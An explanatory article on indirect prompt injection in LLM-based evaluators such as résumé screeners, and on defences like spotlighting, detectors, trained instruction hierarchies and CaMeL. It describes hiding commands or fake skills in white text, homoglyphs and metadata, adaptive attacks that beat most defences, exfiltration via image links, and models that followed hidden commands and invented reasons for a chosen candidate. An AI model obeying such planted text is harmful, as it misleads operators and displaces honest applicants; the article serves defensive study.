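# Indirect prompt injection defences in LLM-based evaluation and screening systems

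## How a submission can carry instructions to the model that assesses it

In indirect prompt injection, someone manipulates a large language model by placing text in a document, web page or email that the model later processes as part of a task. Any software built on language models can be vulnerable. The technique poses a particular problem for evaluators, the models that read a document and return a score, label, ranking or review, because the person who wrote the document usually gains from a good result. Employers use evaluators for the first pass through job applications, and other organisations use them to review papers, grade student work and screen online content.

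A language model continues a passage by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text. Developers then train models to follow requests in ordinary language, so an operator (the organisation that runs an evaluator) can set one up by describing the task in English and attaching the document. Because the evaluator is programmed mostly in English, an applicant can also write instructions for it in the submission.

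### One résumé, from upload to decision

Suppose an applicant for a data engineering job uploads a résumé as a PDF. The employer is the operator, the applicant is the submitter and the résumé is the submission. The recruiting software stores the file, which has no effect yet.

Next the software extracts the text. A PDF stores characters along with the position, size and colour in which to draw them. A recruiter who opens the file sees the drawn page, but an ordinary extraction tool collects the characters regardless of how they would look, so its output can include hidden text that a person would not see on the page. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined nearly 200,000 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them.

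The software then assembles the prompt, the full passage that the model will receive, from the operator's instructions, the job description and the extracted résumé. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), an open-source defence and test set for résumé screening, includes a deliberately naive version of this step as a baseline. This baseline gathers all the text in the file, displayed or not, and appends it straight after the instructions with no marker between them. Assembly turns submitted text into a possible instruction because the résumé, until then a file from a known sender, becomes part of the same passage as the employer's own words.

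The model runs on that passage and returns a verdict. In the experiments in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the verdict was "no match", "potential match" or "strong match". The software sorts the applicants, a recruiter looks at those ranked highest, and the employer tells each applicant the outcome. A recruiter who opens only the highly rated files sees the manipulated résumé late in the process and may never see the honest one it displaced.

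### Why the model has no boundary of its own

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also uses a CV screener to explain the problem to security professionals. His example appears in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types something into a web form and the database runs it as a command. The proper fix is a parameterised query, which stops the database engine from ever interpreting the user's entry as a command, whatever the entry contains.

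A language model predicts the next token from the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Operators make that distinction, and defences try to impose it on the model. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, so operators should aim to reduce its likelihood and the damage it can do. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

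Developers divide the text a chat model receives into roles, with special markers around the system's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and material fetched from outside. The model is supposed to use outside material as information and never follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell which marker was present. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening and found that its results depended almost entirely on how the text was written. It gave the passages of model reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning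 when the markers were correct, 83% when all markers were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as user input.

In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where their measure of confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The mechanism does not depend on the task, but they studied chat models and agents, so the size of the effect in an evaluator is unknown.

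Barach divides the prompt into two regions, *I* for the operator's instructions and *D* for the candidate's content, and calls an injection possible when any candidate text lies in *I*. The naive pipeline always meets this condition because it does not separate the regions. But the condition describes only how the operator lays out the prompt. A model may still treat text in *D* as a command, and Barach accepts that a hosted model without special training will only partially observe the separation.

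### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The programmer Simon Willison named "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, Willison (2025) says that an attack counts as prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. The *prompt injection* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly describes an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer.

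In direct prompt injection, the case that early discussion assumed, the attacker is the system's main user and types the text in. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the system plants text in material that the system is likely to retrieve while serving somebody else. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other targets, and argued that once an application feeds retrieved text to a model, processing that text is comparable to running a stranger's code. Most of their cases concern assistants, with harms such as stolen data and fraud. They mention evaluators only in a remark that an attacker could email text to an automated spam detector. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes the two types by whether the attacker controls the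 query (direct) or a resource that the model ingests (indirect).

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the restrictions on what a model will produce, typically to extract harmful content. NIST treats it as one kind of direct prompting attack, while Willison distinguishes it from prompt injection because jailbreaking targets the model's safety filters and prompt injection targets the application around the model. Willison acknowledges that the two overlap considerably, since an attacker can sometimes use either to achieve the other.

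The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters for assessment. Someone who jailbreaks a model is trying to get output that its developer has forbidden, whereas an applicant who puts instructions for the model in a résumé is trying to get a "strong match", which the operator wants the system to return for some applicants. Mu and colleagues make the same distinction, describing an attack on the integrity of the decision whose output is harmless as text. There is therefore no obvious reason why training a model to refuse dangerous requests would make it refuse a request for a favourable rating. Willison similarly warns buyers that a detector trained on jailbreaks may miss an injection written for a particular application.

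### When the submitter writes the evaluator's input

In the original account of indirect injection, the attacker plants a page that has no effect unless an assistant happens to retrieve it. An applicant doesn't depend on chance, because the employer asks for the document and routinely feeds it to the model. Barach describes this as an inversion of the usual trust between an assessor and the material, in which the party with the most to gain supplies the evidence and controls every character of it.

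However, a human may open the file. The inserted text therefore has to reach the model through text extraction but go unnoticed by a recruiter reading the page. Attackers do not face this constraint with most targets of indirect injection. Defenders can use it by looking for hidden text, which honest applicants seldom have a reason to include. How much the constraint deters attackers depends on how often recruiters open files. It does not prevent false claims in plain view, which Barach sets aside as a problem of truthfulness.

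In their threat model, Zhang and colleagues assume that a job applicant knows employers commonly use automated screening but does not know the prompt, the extraction software or the design of the system, and cannot send it trial queries. They found that over 90% of hidden insertions contained no command, despite the term "injection", and were simply presented as evidence, such as extra skills. The applicant's limited knowledge of the system may help explain this.

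The victims also differ from those of an attack on a personal assistant, which typically harms the assistant's user. When a submitter manipulates an evaluator, the operator makes a bad decision and another applicant loses a place, with no sign that anything happened. A defence that misfires can harm honest applicants too, so any evaluation of a defence has to count that harm as well as the attacks stopped.

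### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Mu and colleagues write the evaluator as a function of a job description and a résumé. In general form this is

*v* = *f*(*c*, *s*)

where *c* is the criteria, *s* the submission and *v* the verdict. For a journal, *c* would be the reviewing guidelines and *s* the paper. The three hiring labels get the values 0, 1 and 2, so that one verdict can be higher than another. The notation gives *c* and *s* a slot each, which is how the operator thinks of them. The model receives both in one string, so a change to *s* can alter how the model applies *c*.

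Let *s*′ be the same submission with text inserted. The attack succeeds if *f*(*c*, *s*′) > *f*(*c*, *s*), and the attack success rate is the share of manipulated submissions for which this holds. Suppose ten of 100 applicants insert text into their résumés. Researchers run the original and altered versions of those ten résumés through the evaluator. Six get a higher label with the insertion, three get the same label, and one already had the top label and could not rise. The attack success rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. With a defence switched on, only two rise, so the rate falls by 40 percentage points to 20%.

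The baseline is the evaluator's own verdict on the clean submission, because it is hard to establish an agreed right answer. When Mu and colleagues gave three models the same 463 unmanipulated pairs of job and candidate, all three chose the same label in only 20.7% of cases. Three human annotators with hiring experience agreed unanimously on 20 of 61 pairs. A higher verdict therefore shows that the manipulation influenced the model, but not whether the applicant deserved the job. To examine that question, the same team looked at the 19 pairs that all their annotators had rejected. The models rated 5.3% of these as potential or strong matches when the résumés were clean and 42.2% when they were manipulated, which is a large increase, though in a small sample.

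Studies define attack success differently, so their rates are not always comparable. Barach scores on a 100-point scale and counts an attack as successful if the model followed an inserted command, the score rose by more than ten points, or the verdict reached the top class. An employer normally has only *s*′, so it cannot compute an attack success rate for real applicants unless it removes the suspect text and runs the evaluator again.

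A false rejection is an honest submission that the system turns down because a defence is on. Suppose that 40 of the 90 honest applicants in the example reach the recruiter without the defence, and only 34 of those 40 reach the recruiter with it. The six false rejections are 6.7% of all honest applicants but 15% of those who would otherwise have got through, so the choice of denominator strongly affects how harmful the defence seems. Mu and colleagues report the effect as a share of all honest candidates. Adding a warning about cheating to the evaluator's instructions lowered the acceptance rate for these candidates from 46.2% to 33.7%, a drop of 12.5 percentage points. This means that at least 27% of the honest candidates who would have passed without the warning were rejected with it.

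Precision and recall apply to detectors, which flag suspicious files. Suppose a detector goes through the same 100 résumés with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged files that are manipulated, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of manipulated files that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The four honest applicants who were flagged are wrongly rejected only if the operator rejects on a flag alone; Barach recommends sending flagged files to a person. Outside a test set, recall is much harder to measure than precision, because it requires knowing about the files that the detector missed.

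Barach's detector flagged 68 of 72 manipulated résumés and none of the 32 clean ones in a synthetic collection, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 94.4%. More than two thirds of that collection was manipulated, compared with roughly 1% of the hireEZ résumés. A detector that flags even a few honest files loses precision quickly as manipulation becomes rarer.

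## Methods of manipulation that have been made public

Published attacks on evaluators differ in what the inserted text does and in how it reaches the model. The two are largely independent, since a submitter can hide a command or a false job title by the same method. Mu and colleagues, for instance, built 16 test attacks by putting four kinds of content in each of four places in a résumé.

### What the inserted text does

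Instruction injection is a command addressed to the model, usually telling it what verdict to give. Zhang and colleagues found real résumés containing bare demands, orders to disregard the operator's instructions, false signals that the assessment was already complete, and combinations of these. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) catalogues four types of prompt in research papers, all of them instructions.

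In data injection, the submitter adds hidden material that looks like ordinary evidence rather than a command, such as skills, past jobs, degrees or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues found that skills were the most common choice. They suggest this is because many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields and match keywords against the job. A hidden skill ends up in the skills field and counts towards the match, whereas the software may discard a command before any model reads it. This explanation is a hypothesis, because their data did not include application outcomes.

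A submitter can also insert text that purports to change the criteria. Mu and colleagues tested hidden notes saying that the employer had relaxed the job requirements. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) suggests why this might work. When a model has to decide whether an email is spam or a comment is toxic, it often lists criteria and uses them to justify its answer. If the submitted text contains invented criteria in a similar form, the model may adopt them in its reasoning. It still carries out its assigned task, but by a different standard. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) describes a similar attack on systems that rank passages by relevance, in which the attacker redefines "relevant".

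An evaluator's verdict can be written as *v* = *f*(*c*, *s*), where *c* is the criteria and *s* is the submission. Instruction injection dictates *v*, and data injection adds false evidence to *s*. In a third method, the submitter presents a false change of criteria as though it belonged to *c*. Actual attacks can combine these methods. In Mu and colleagues' tests, some of the notes about relaxed requirements also contained instructions to give a particular verdict, so the results for that class do not isolate the effect of changing the criteria.

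### A case study in recruiting

A hidden command can affect the reasons an evaluator gives as well as its choice. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, examined both effects using three invented CVs for a data science job. The best candidate had a PhD in computational linguistics, another was qualified but weaker, and the worst was a business graduate who had worked only as a supermarket cashier. Wirth gave the CVs to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B, a standard model and one trained to reason step by step before answering, and asked each to recommend a candidate.

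With clean CVs, both models chose the linguist. When Wirth hid a simple command in the cashier's CV, both chose the cashier. The standard model justified its choice by citing technical experience that was not in the CV, which a recruiter could discover by checking. The reasoning model invented no skills and argued from cultural fit, which is much harder to check.

Wirth then tried a more elaborate command with deliberately illogical demands to present weaknesses as strengths. The standard model left out the least plausible demand. The reasoning model followed that demand, but its recommendation contained a phrase that exposed the reframing. This was a qualitative study of one model family, and Wirth did not measure how often either pattern occurs.

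### How the text reaches the model

Submitters can hide text by giving it a colour or size that a reader will not notice, or by placing it outside the visible page or behind something else. Zhang and colleagues also list PDF layers, since extraction software may read a layer that the viewer does not display. Text can also be hidden in metadata or in comments in a file's markup, which normally do not appear on the page.

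Character encoding covers two different methods in Barach's test set. One uses invisible characters. The other replaces letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, which disguises the wording from a filter but leaves it readable to a recruiter. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *The Devil is in the Context*. Their general classification of prompt injections separates whether a person can see the text from whether that person could understand it without translating or decoding it.

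They also point out that whether text is hidden depends on how it is viewed. A browser doesn't display the comments in a web page's code, but anyone reading the code can see them. Similarly, a recruiter whose software displays the text extracted from a résumé could see a passage that is invisible in the PDF.

Injections on the web are often hidden too. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected systems, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not render. Most seem to have been aimed at crawlers and data scrapers, and only 48 promoted a job candidate, so the study provides good evidence of where injections are hidden but little information about evaluators.

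Finally, a submitter can write the manipulative text as visible self-praise. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested a sentence that praised the candidate without adding facts or instructing the model. Résumés often contain sentences like this, so a recruiter who noticed it might not find it suspicious.

### Why concealment gives defenders a signal

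Hidden text has to survive extraction yet stay unseen, so the extracted characters do not match the rendered page. An operator can look for this mismatch without knowing what the hidden text contains.

Wording is an unreliable sign of an attack. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Such filters are even less useful against data injection, such as a hidden list of skills. Once the software has extracted the text, the hidden list looks just like an honest one, and Zhang and colleagues argue that no method relying on the text alone can tell them apart.

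Barach describes the attacker's problem as a "concealment dilemma". An attacker can paraphrase a command to get it past a filter for known wording, but if the paraphrase is hidden, a check for hidden text can catch it. To avoid both checks, the attacker has to leave the paraphrased command visible, where a recruiter may read it. All four manipulated résumés that Barach's detector missed had paraphrased commands in visible text. However, Barach wrote both the attacks and the detector, and the test set did not include PDFs, so the result illustrates the argument better than it shows how well such a detector would work in practice.

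The dilemma is weaker where recruiters seldom open the files. There may also be nothing to compare, for example when an application form accepts only plain text. Some mismatches are innocent. Zhang and colleagues found decorative text in the background colour, watermark fragments left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers. A mismatch shows that a person could not see some of the text, but the operator still has to work out why.

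### Hand-written attacks and automated search

A person can write any of these insertions by hand. Researchers have also generated attacks automatically, using a program that repeatedly alters the inserted text and keeps changes that bring the model's output closer to what the attacker wants. Some methods require full access to the model, others require only query access, and a few involve no direct interaction with the target. The resulting text is often meaningless to a human reader.

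Zhang and colleagues found no attacks of this type in the hireEZ résumés. All the injections they identified were readable. This fits their assumption that applicants cannot send trial queries to the employer's system.

Other studies also suggest that people mostly reuse simple material. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025) describe cases found at the job site Indeed, where both work. The injections often consisted of phrases that circulate online as ways to beat screening software, and in every case the applicant had hidden them in tiny white text. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections they found on the web into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of all instances.

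These findings probably understate the variety of attacks. Khodayari and colleagues began with a list of 3,963 known phrases and variations on them, so their search favoured familiar wording and would have missed a meaningless string. The detector that Zhang and colleagues used looked for hidden text whatever its wording, but then used a language model to judge whether each passage was manipulation or a formatting accident, and a meaningless string could easily look like an accident. Still, the evidence supports their practical conclusion that defences against hand-written attacks are worth having now, even if automated search could defeat some of them later.

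An insertion can count as hand-written even if a language model drafted it. Akdemir and Levy generated their ten test insertions with Google's Gemini 2.5 and then edited them. The text is readable and general-purpose, like text written by a person, and anyone with a chatbot could produce something similar. Automated search differs in that a program tunes the text against a model.

### What counts as prompt injection

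Authors disagree about how many of these methods count as prompt injection. Under the narrow definition, the text must act as an instruction. David C gives the example of a CV whose text the system treats as a command. Khodayari and colleagues counted a passage only if it functioned as an instruction to an automated model, and excluded descriptive text. Akdemir and Levy also use the term for hidden instructions, the only method they reported from real résumés.

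Keyword stuffing is the main difficulty for this view. Wirth notes that applicants were already hiding copies of job descriptions in their résumés when screening software only matched keywords. Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills and experience in files dating back to 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models. They count these as data injection because the content is relevant to hiring and the applicant deliberately concealed it. Mu and colleagues also compare hidden keywords to keyword stuffing and treat them as an attack. The meaning of "prompt injection" can shift even within a single page. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article about the hireEZ study, defines it as embedding hidden commands and then gives invisible keywords as an example.

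The argument for counting hidden keywords as prompt injection is that the applicant has the same aim as one who hides instructions, uses the same concealment and takes the place of the same honest competitor. The argument against is that the model reads the keywords as evidence, though false, rather than as an instruction, much as a keyword counter would, or a recruiter who believed the claim. Under Zhang and colleagues' own general definition, the attacker gets the model to perform a different task from the intended one, which a hidden skill does not do. If only instructions count, the share of hireEZ résumés with an injection falls from about 1% to less than 0.1%.

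Barach distinguishes hidden fabricated qualifications from visible ones, and ResumeShield removes only the hidden ones. Separating the applicant's text from the operator's instructions would not help with a visible false claim, because the model already treats it as material to judge, so someone has to check whether the claim is true.

Baxi and colleagues define prompt injection more broadly in one respect, as self-promotional text that introduces no new qualifications but aims to influence the model, so visible praise can count. They asked two models to rank ten synthetic résumés and inserted either praise or a command into one of them. When the résumés were equally good, praise improved the altered résumé's rank in 86% of rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2, about as often as a command did. With GPT-4o-mini, praise improved the rank in 7% of rounds and a command in 60%. The DeepSeek-V3.2 results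 give some support to the broader definition, because a definition that requires an instruction would exclude text that was about as effective.

This definition is so broad that it covers much of what honest applicants write about themselves. Yet read literally, it excludes most of what Zhang and colleagues found, because a hidden claim to a skill does introduce a new qualification, at least on paper.

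Chang and colleagues argue that the same sentence may be a legitimate request or an injection, depending on what the user asked for and which sources the system trusts, so the text alone cannot show which it is. They classify only injected instructions, so their scheme does not cover hidden keywords, but their point about context is useful for assessment. A cover letter normally asks for an interview, and an employer expects the model to read that request as part of the letter. A sentence telling the model to recommend an interview is different, because the employer never gave the applicant authority over the assessment.

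## Defences in assistants and browsing agents

Most work on defences against prompt injection concerns assistants, which answer questions using a person's email or files, and agents, which also run code, use websites or send messages for that person. Attackers usually want these systems to leak private data or do something the user never asked for. The attack success rate here is the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted.

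Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this is misleading, because a real attacker can learn how a defence works and adapt to it. They tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, using three automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues largely followed each paper's own test procedure, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences against each other.

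### Marking untrusted text

In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting to help a model distinguish its instructions from an outside document. The application transforms the document so that it looks different from the rest of the prompt. In the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), it explains the transformation and tells the model to obey nothing in the document. Spotlighting changes only the prompt, so an operator can use it without retraining the model.

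*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* describes three versions of spotlighting. Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the document. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout it, for example between every two words. Encoding converts the whole document into a standard code such as base64, which a capable model can read but which looks nothing like the operator's English. The versions differ in how easy they are to set up, how well they prevent injection and how much they interfere with the model's task.

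In all three, an attack's success still depends on whether the model complies with what it reads. Microsoft therefore calls spotlighting a probabilistic defence, because it makes attacks less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee that they fail. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, models judged the role of a passage mainly by its style, which suggests one reason a label might not be enough.

Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following the request. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both methods, and the human contestants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. However,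 Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as marking the trusted text, whereas Microsoft marks the untrusted text, so their result may not apply equally to all three versions. Researchers have also tried spotlighting on résumés, where the attacker has fewer chances to adapt.

### Scanning text before the model uses it

A detector is a separate model, usually much smaller than the assistant, that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an attack. If the estimate passes a threshold, the application blocks the text or takes some other precaution. Developers train most detectors on ordinary prompts and known attacks. Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, covers several languages, and the company updates it as new attack techniques appear.

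Detectors are easy to add because they leave the main model unchanged, but they are less reliable against attacks that read like normal business correspondence. Lowering the detection threshold catches more of these attacks but also flags more harmless documents. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search to achieve attack success rates above 90% against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. Their success rate against a fourth detector, PIGuard, was 71%.

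These conditions favoured the attacker, since the search program received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. But the human contestants also found 123 successful attacks under the strictest setting, and combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks. This could be valuable in practice because real attackers often reuse the same phrases.

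Other detectors look for changes in a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the document. If the model fails, the document has probably diverted it. Nasr and colleagues tested this defence on two labelling tasks, so their experiment is unusually close to an evaluator's work. The operator asked for one kind of label, such as positive or negative, and the attacker tried to make the model label the text as spam or not spam instead. The attacks evaded the detector every time, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence.

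MELON, a defence for agents, runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary the second time. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the document it is reading probably prompted the action. An automated search for attacks that get past MELON succeeded in 76% of attempts without knowledge of its design, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

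Microsoft researchers have also developed TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activations for signs that the model has been diverted from its task. This method does not rely on the document's wording, but it requires access to the activations, which operators who use a model through an online service normally lack.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can also train the main model to give different sources different levels of authority. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the system's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a web page or other outside material. They trained a model on examples where these sources conflicted and rewarded it for following the higher-ranked one. The operator needs no extra software at run time but must assign each piece of text the correct role.

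StruQ, short for "structured queries", combines training with a stricter input format. A program uses reserved markers to put the operator's instructions and the document in separate slots. It removes any copies of those markers from the document so that an attacker cannot use them there. StruQ also fine-tunes the model on examples in which the document slot contains a command and the correct response ignores it. A later method, SecAlign, uses pairs of responses to the same input and trains the model to favour the response that follows the operator over the one that follows the injected command.

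Placing instructions and documents in separate slots, divided by reserved markers, resembles the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, but only part of the protection is guaranteed. Ordinary software can ensure that the document contains no reserved markers. The model learns to respect the boundary between the slots through training, and may fail to do so when an attack is unlike those it was trained on.

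Nasr and colleagues' attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried, using its developers' own measure of whether an attacker could make the model print a chosen phrase. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model Meta researchers released in 2025, but an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare these results to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Training protected image models better when developers generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

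OpenAI now takes a similar approach. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while also training them to keep completing legitimate tasks. The second aim is important because a model that ignored every request in a document could not, for instance, deal with the tasks listed in an email when a user asked it to.

### Limiting what an injection can cause

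The defences above are meant to stop a model from obeying an injected command. A developer can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey and design the surrounding software to limit the harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the latest supplier invoice to the company's accountant, with a note of the amount due. In CaMeL, one model receives only this request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts the amount from the invoice but cannot use email or any other tool. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before sending the message, it checks a policy, such as a rule that invoices may go only to addresses in the user's contacts.

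A command hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, because the model that planned the steps never read the invoice. It cannot change the recipient either. It can still make the second model report the wrong amount, which in an evaluator would correspond to the verdict. CaMeL is also less suitable for open-ended tasks, in which an agent has to read something before it can decide what to do next.

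The record-keeping in CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, an older technique from computer security. The software labels data, for example as "confidential" or "untrusted", and anything it derives from that data inherits the label. It can then refuse to send confidential material outside the company, or to take a serious action based on untrusted text, whatever the model outputs. Microsoft has developed FIDES, an information-flow control system for agents.

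A simpler option is for the assistant to ask the user to confirm important actions. This works only if the user notices the problem, and people who get many requests tend to approve them without much thought. Microsoft acknowledges that confirmation makes a product less convenient, but considers it very effective against data leaks and unintended actions.

These designs have faced far less adaptive testing than defences that rely on the model's own behaviour. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested works like CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of one defence that operates outside the model, but leaves testing CaMeL to future work. The original attack on that defence succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack 2.6%, though the sample was very small (*n* = 3). An adaptive attacker can always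 reuse the original attack, so adaptation cannot lower the true success rate, and the fall probably reflects chance or a weak adaptive attack.

CaMeL's main protection does not depend on how persuasive an attack is, so it should withstand attacks better than a detector. Testing would still be useful because the people who write its policies may leave gaps in them.

### How Microsoft combines its defences

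Microsoft combines several of these defences in products such as Copilot, its assistant for office work. An employee might ask Copilot to summarise an email from outside the company, and the email might contain hidden instructions to find confidential files and send their contents to the attacker.

The model's system prompt contains general guidance intended to limit injection, and spotlighting can mark the email as untrusted before the model reads it. Prompt Shields scans the incoming text. If it detects an attack, the application must block the prompt or respond in some other way, and the company's security staff can see the alert alongside other signs of an intrusion.

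If the attack gets through, Copilot can still access only what the employee can access, and the company can use sensitivity labels to restrict the files it draws on. This limits how much the attacker can obtain, though an attack on an employee with broad access still exposes a lot of material.

The attacker also needs a way to get the data out. In one method, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Microsoft, the assistant's answer contains an image stored on the attacker's server. The employee's browser contacts that server to fetch the image and can pass on stolen data in the image's web address. Microsoft blocked this technique, then looked for variants and blocked certain untrusted links as well. Some actions also require the employee's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the employee has to approve and send it.

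Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as spotlighting and Prompt Shields, from deterministic ones, such as access controls and blocked links. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail even if the model behaves unpredictably, and Microsoft prefers these defences where they are available. It says that reliably detecting injections remains an unsolved research problem, and its products therefore do not depend on catching every attack.

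This is a sensible way to protect data, but Microsoft's account gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much each defence contributes. Among other methods, the company has gathered evidence on attacks through a public contest called LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 participants tried to defeat defences around an email assistant. It released over 370,000 of their prompts to other researchers.

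Microsoft also treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as a leak or an unintended action. It points out that any text given to a model is meant to influence the output, and that this influence is often harmless. That definition suits an assistant, but it does not obviously cover a job applicant who uses an injection to gain a few points on a score.

### What developers report about current models

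The following figures from OpenAI and Anthropic date from September 2026, and both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's latest card that month.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in its internal test, up from 96.23%. In a test of the instruction hierarchy, it resisted 99.99% of attempts by a user to override the system's or developer's instructions. Both tests use GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so they may be weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar attacks. The indirect injection result is an average over individual queries, and a persistent attacker can still succeed when the average failure rate is low. If attempts were independent, a 0.21% failure rate would give an attacker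 roughly a one in three chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked on several models. The success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% for an attacker with 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other developers' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

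A model's score on the same benchmark can change considerably. In July 2026, the news site The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two reports, Anthropic expanded the set of attacks and began testing with its fallback system on, which passes some requests to an older model when a filter flags a possible cybersecurity or biology risk.

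Since the benchmark reuses existing attacks, Anthropic also reports tests in which an attacker can refine its methods. Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker, Shade, for coding and for computer use, where the agent operates a computer through its screen. For browser use, Anthropic reused attacks that had worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The percentages below are shares of all attempts against Fable 5.1.

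| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use, reused attacks | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |

In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test adds a classifier that can block a dangerous action before the model carries it out, so an attacker there would have to get past both.

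In the coding tests, measured robustness depended heavily on the attacker. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, the original Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%, on the same 40 scenarios. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), from a team at Google DeepMind, similarly concludes that prompt injection is far from solved, even though models now score almost perfectly on some benchmarks. It adds that more capable models can generate more complex attacks, and recommends against relying on the model's training alone.

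Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than an estimate of real-world risk. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually does not know the details of the target system and may attract attention by trying repeatedly. Still, with the probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

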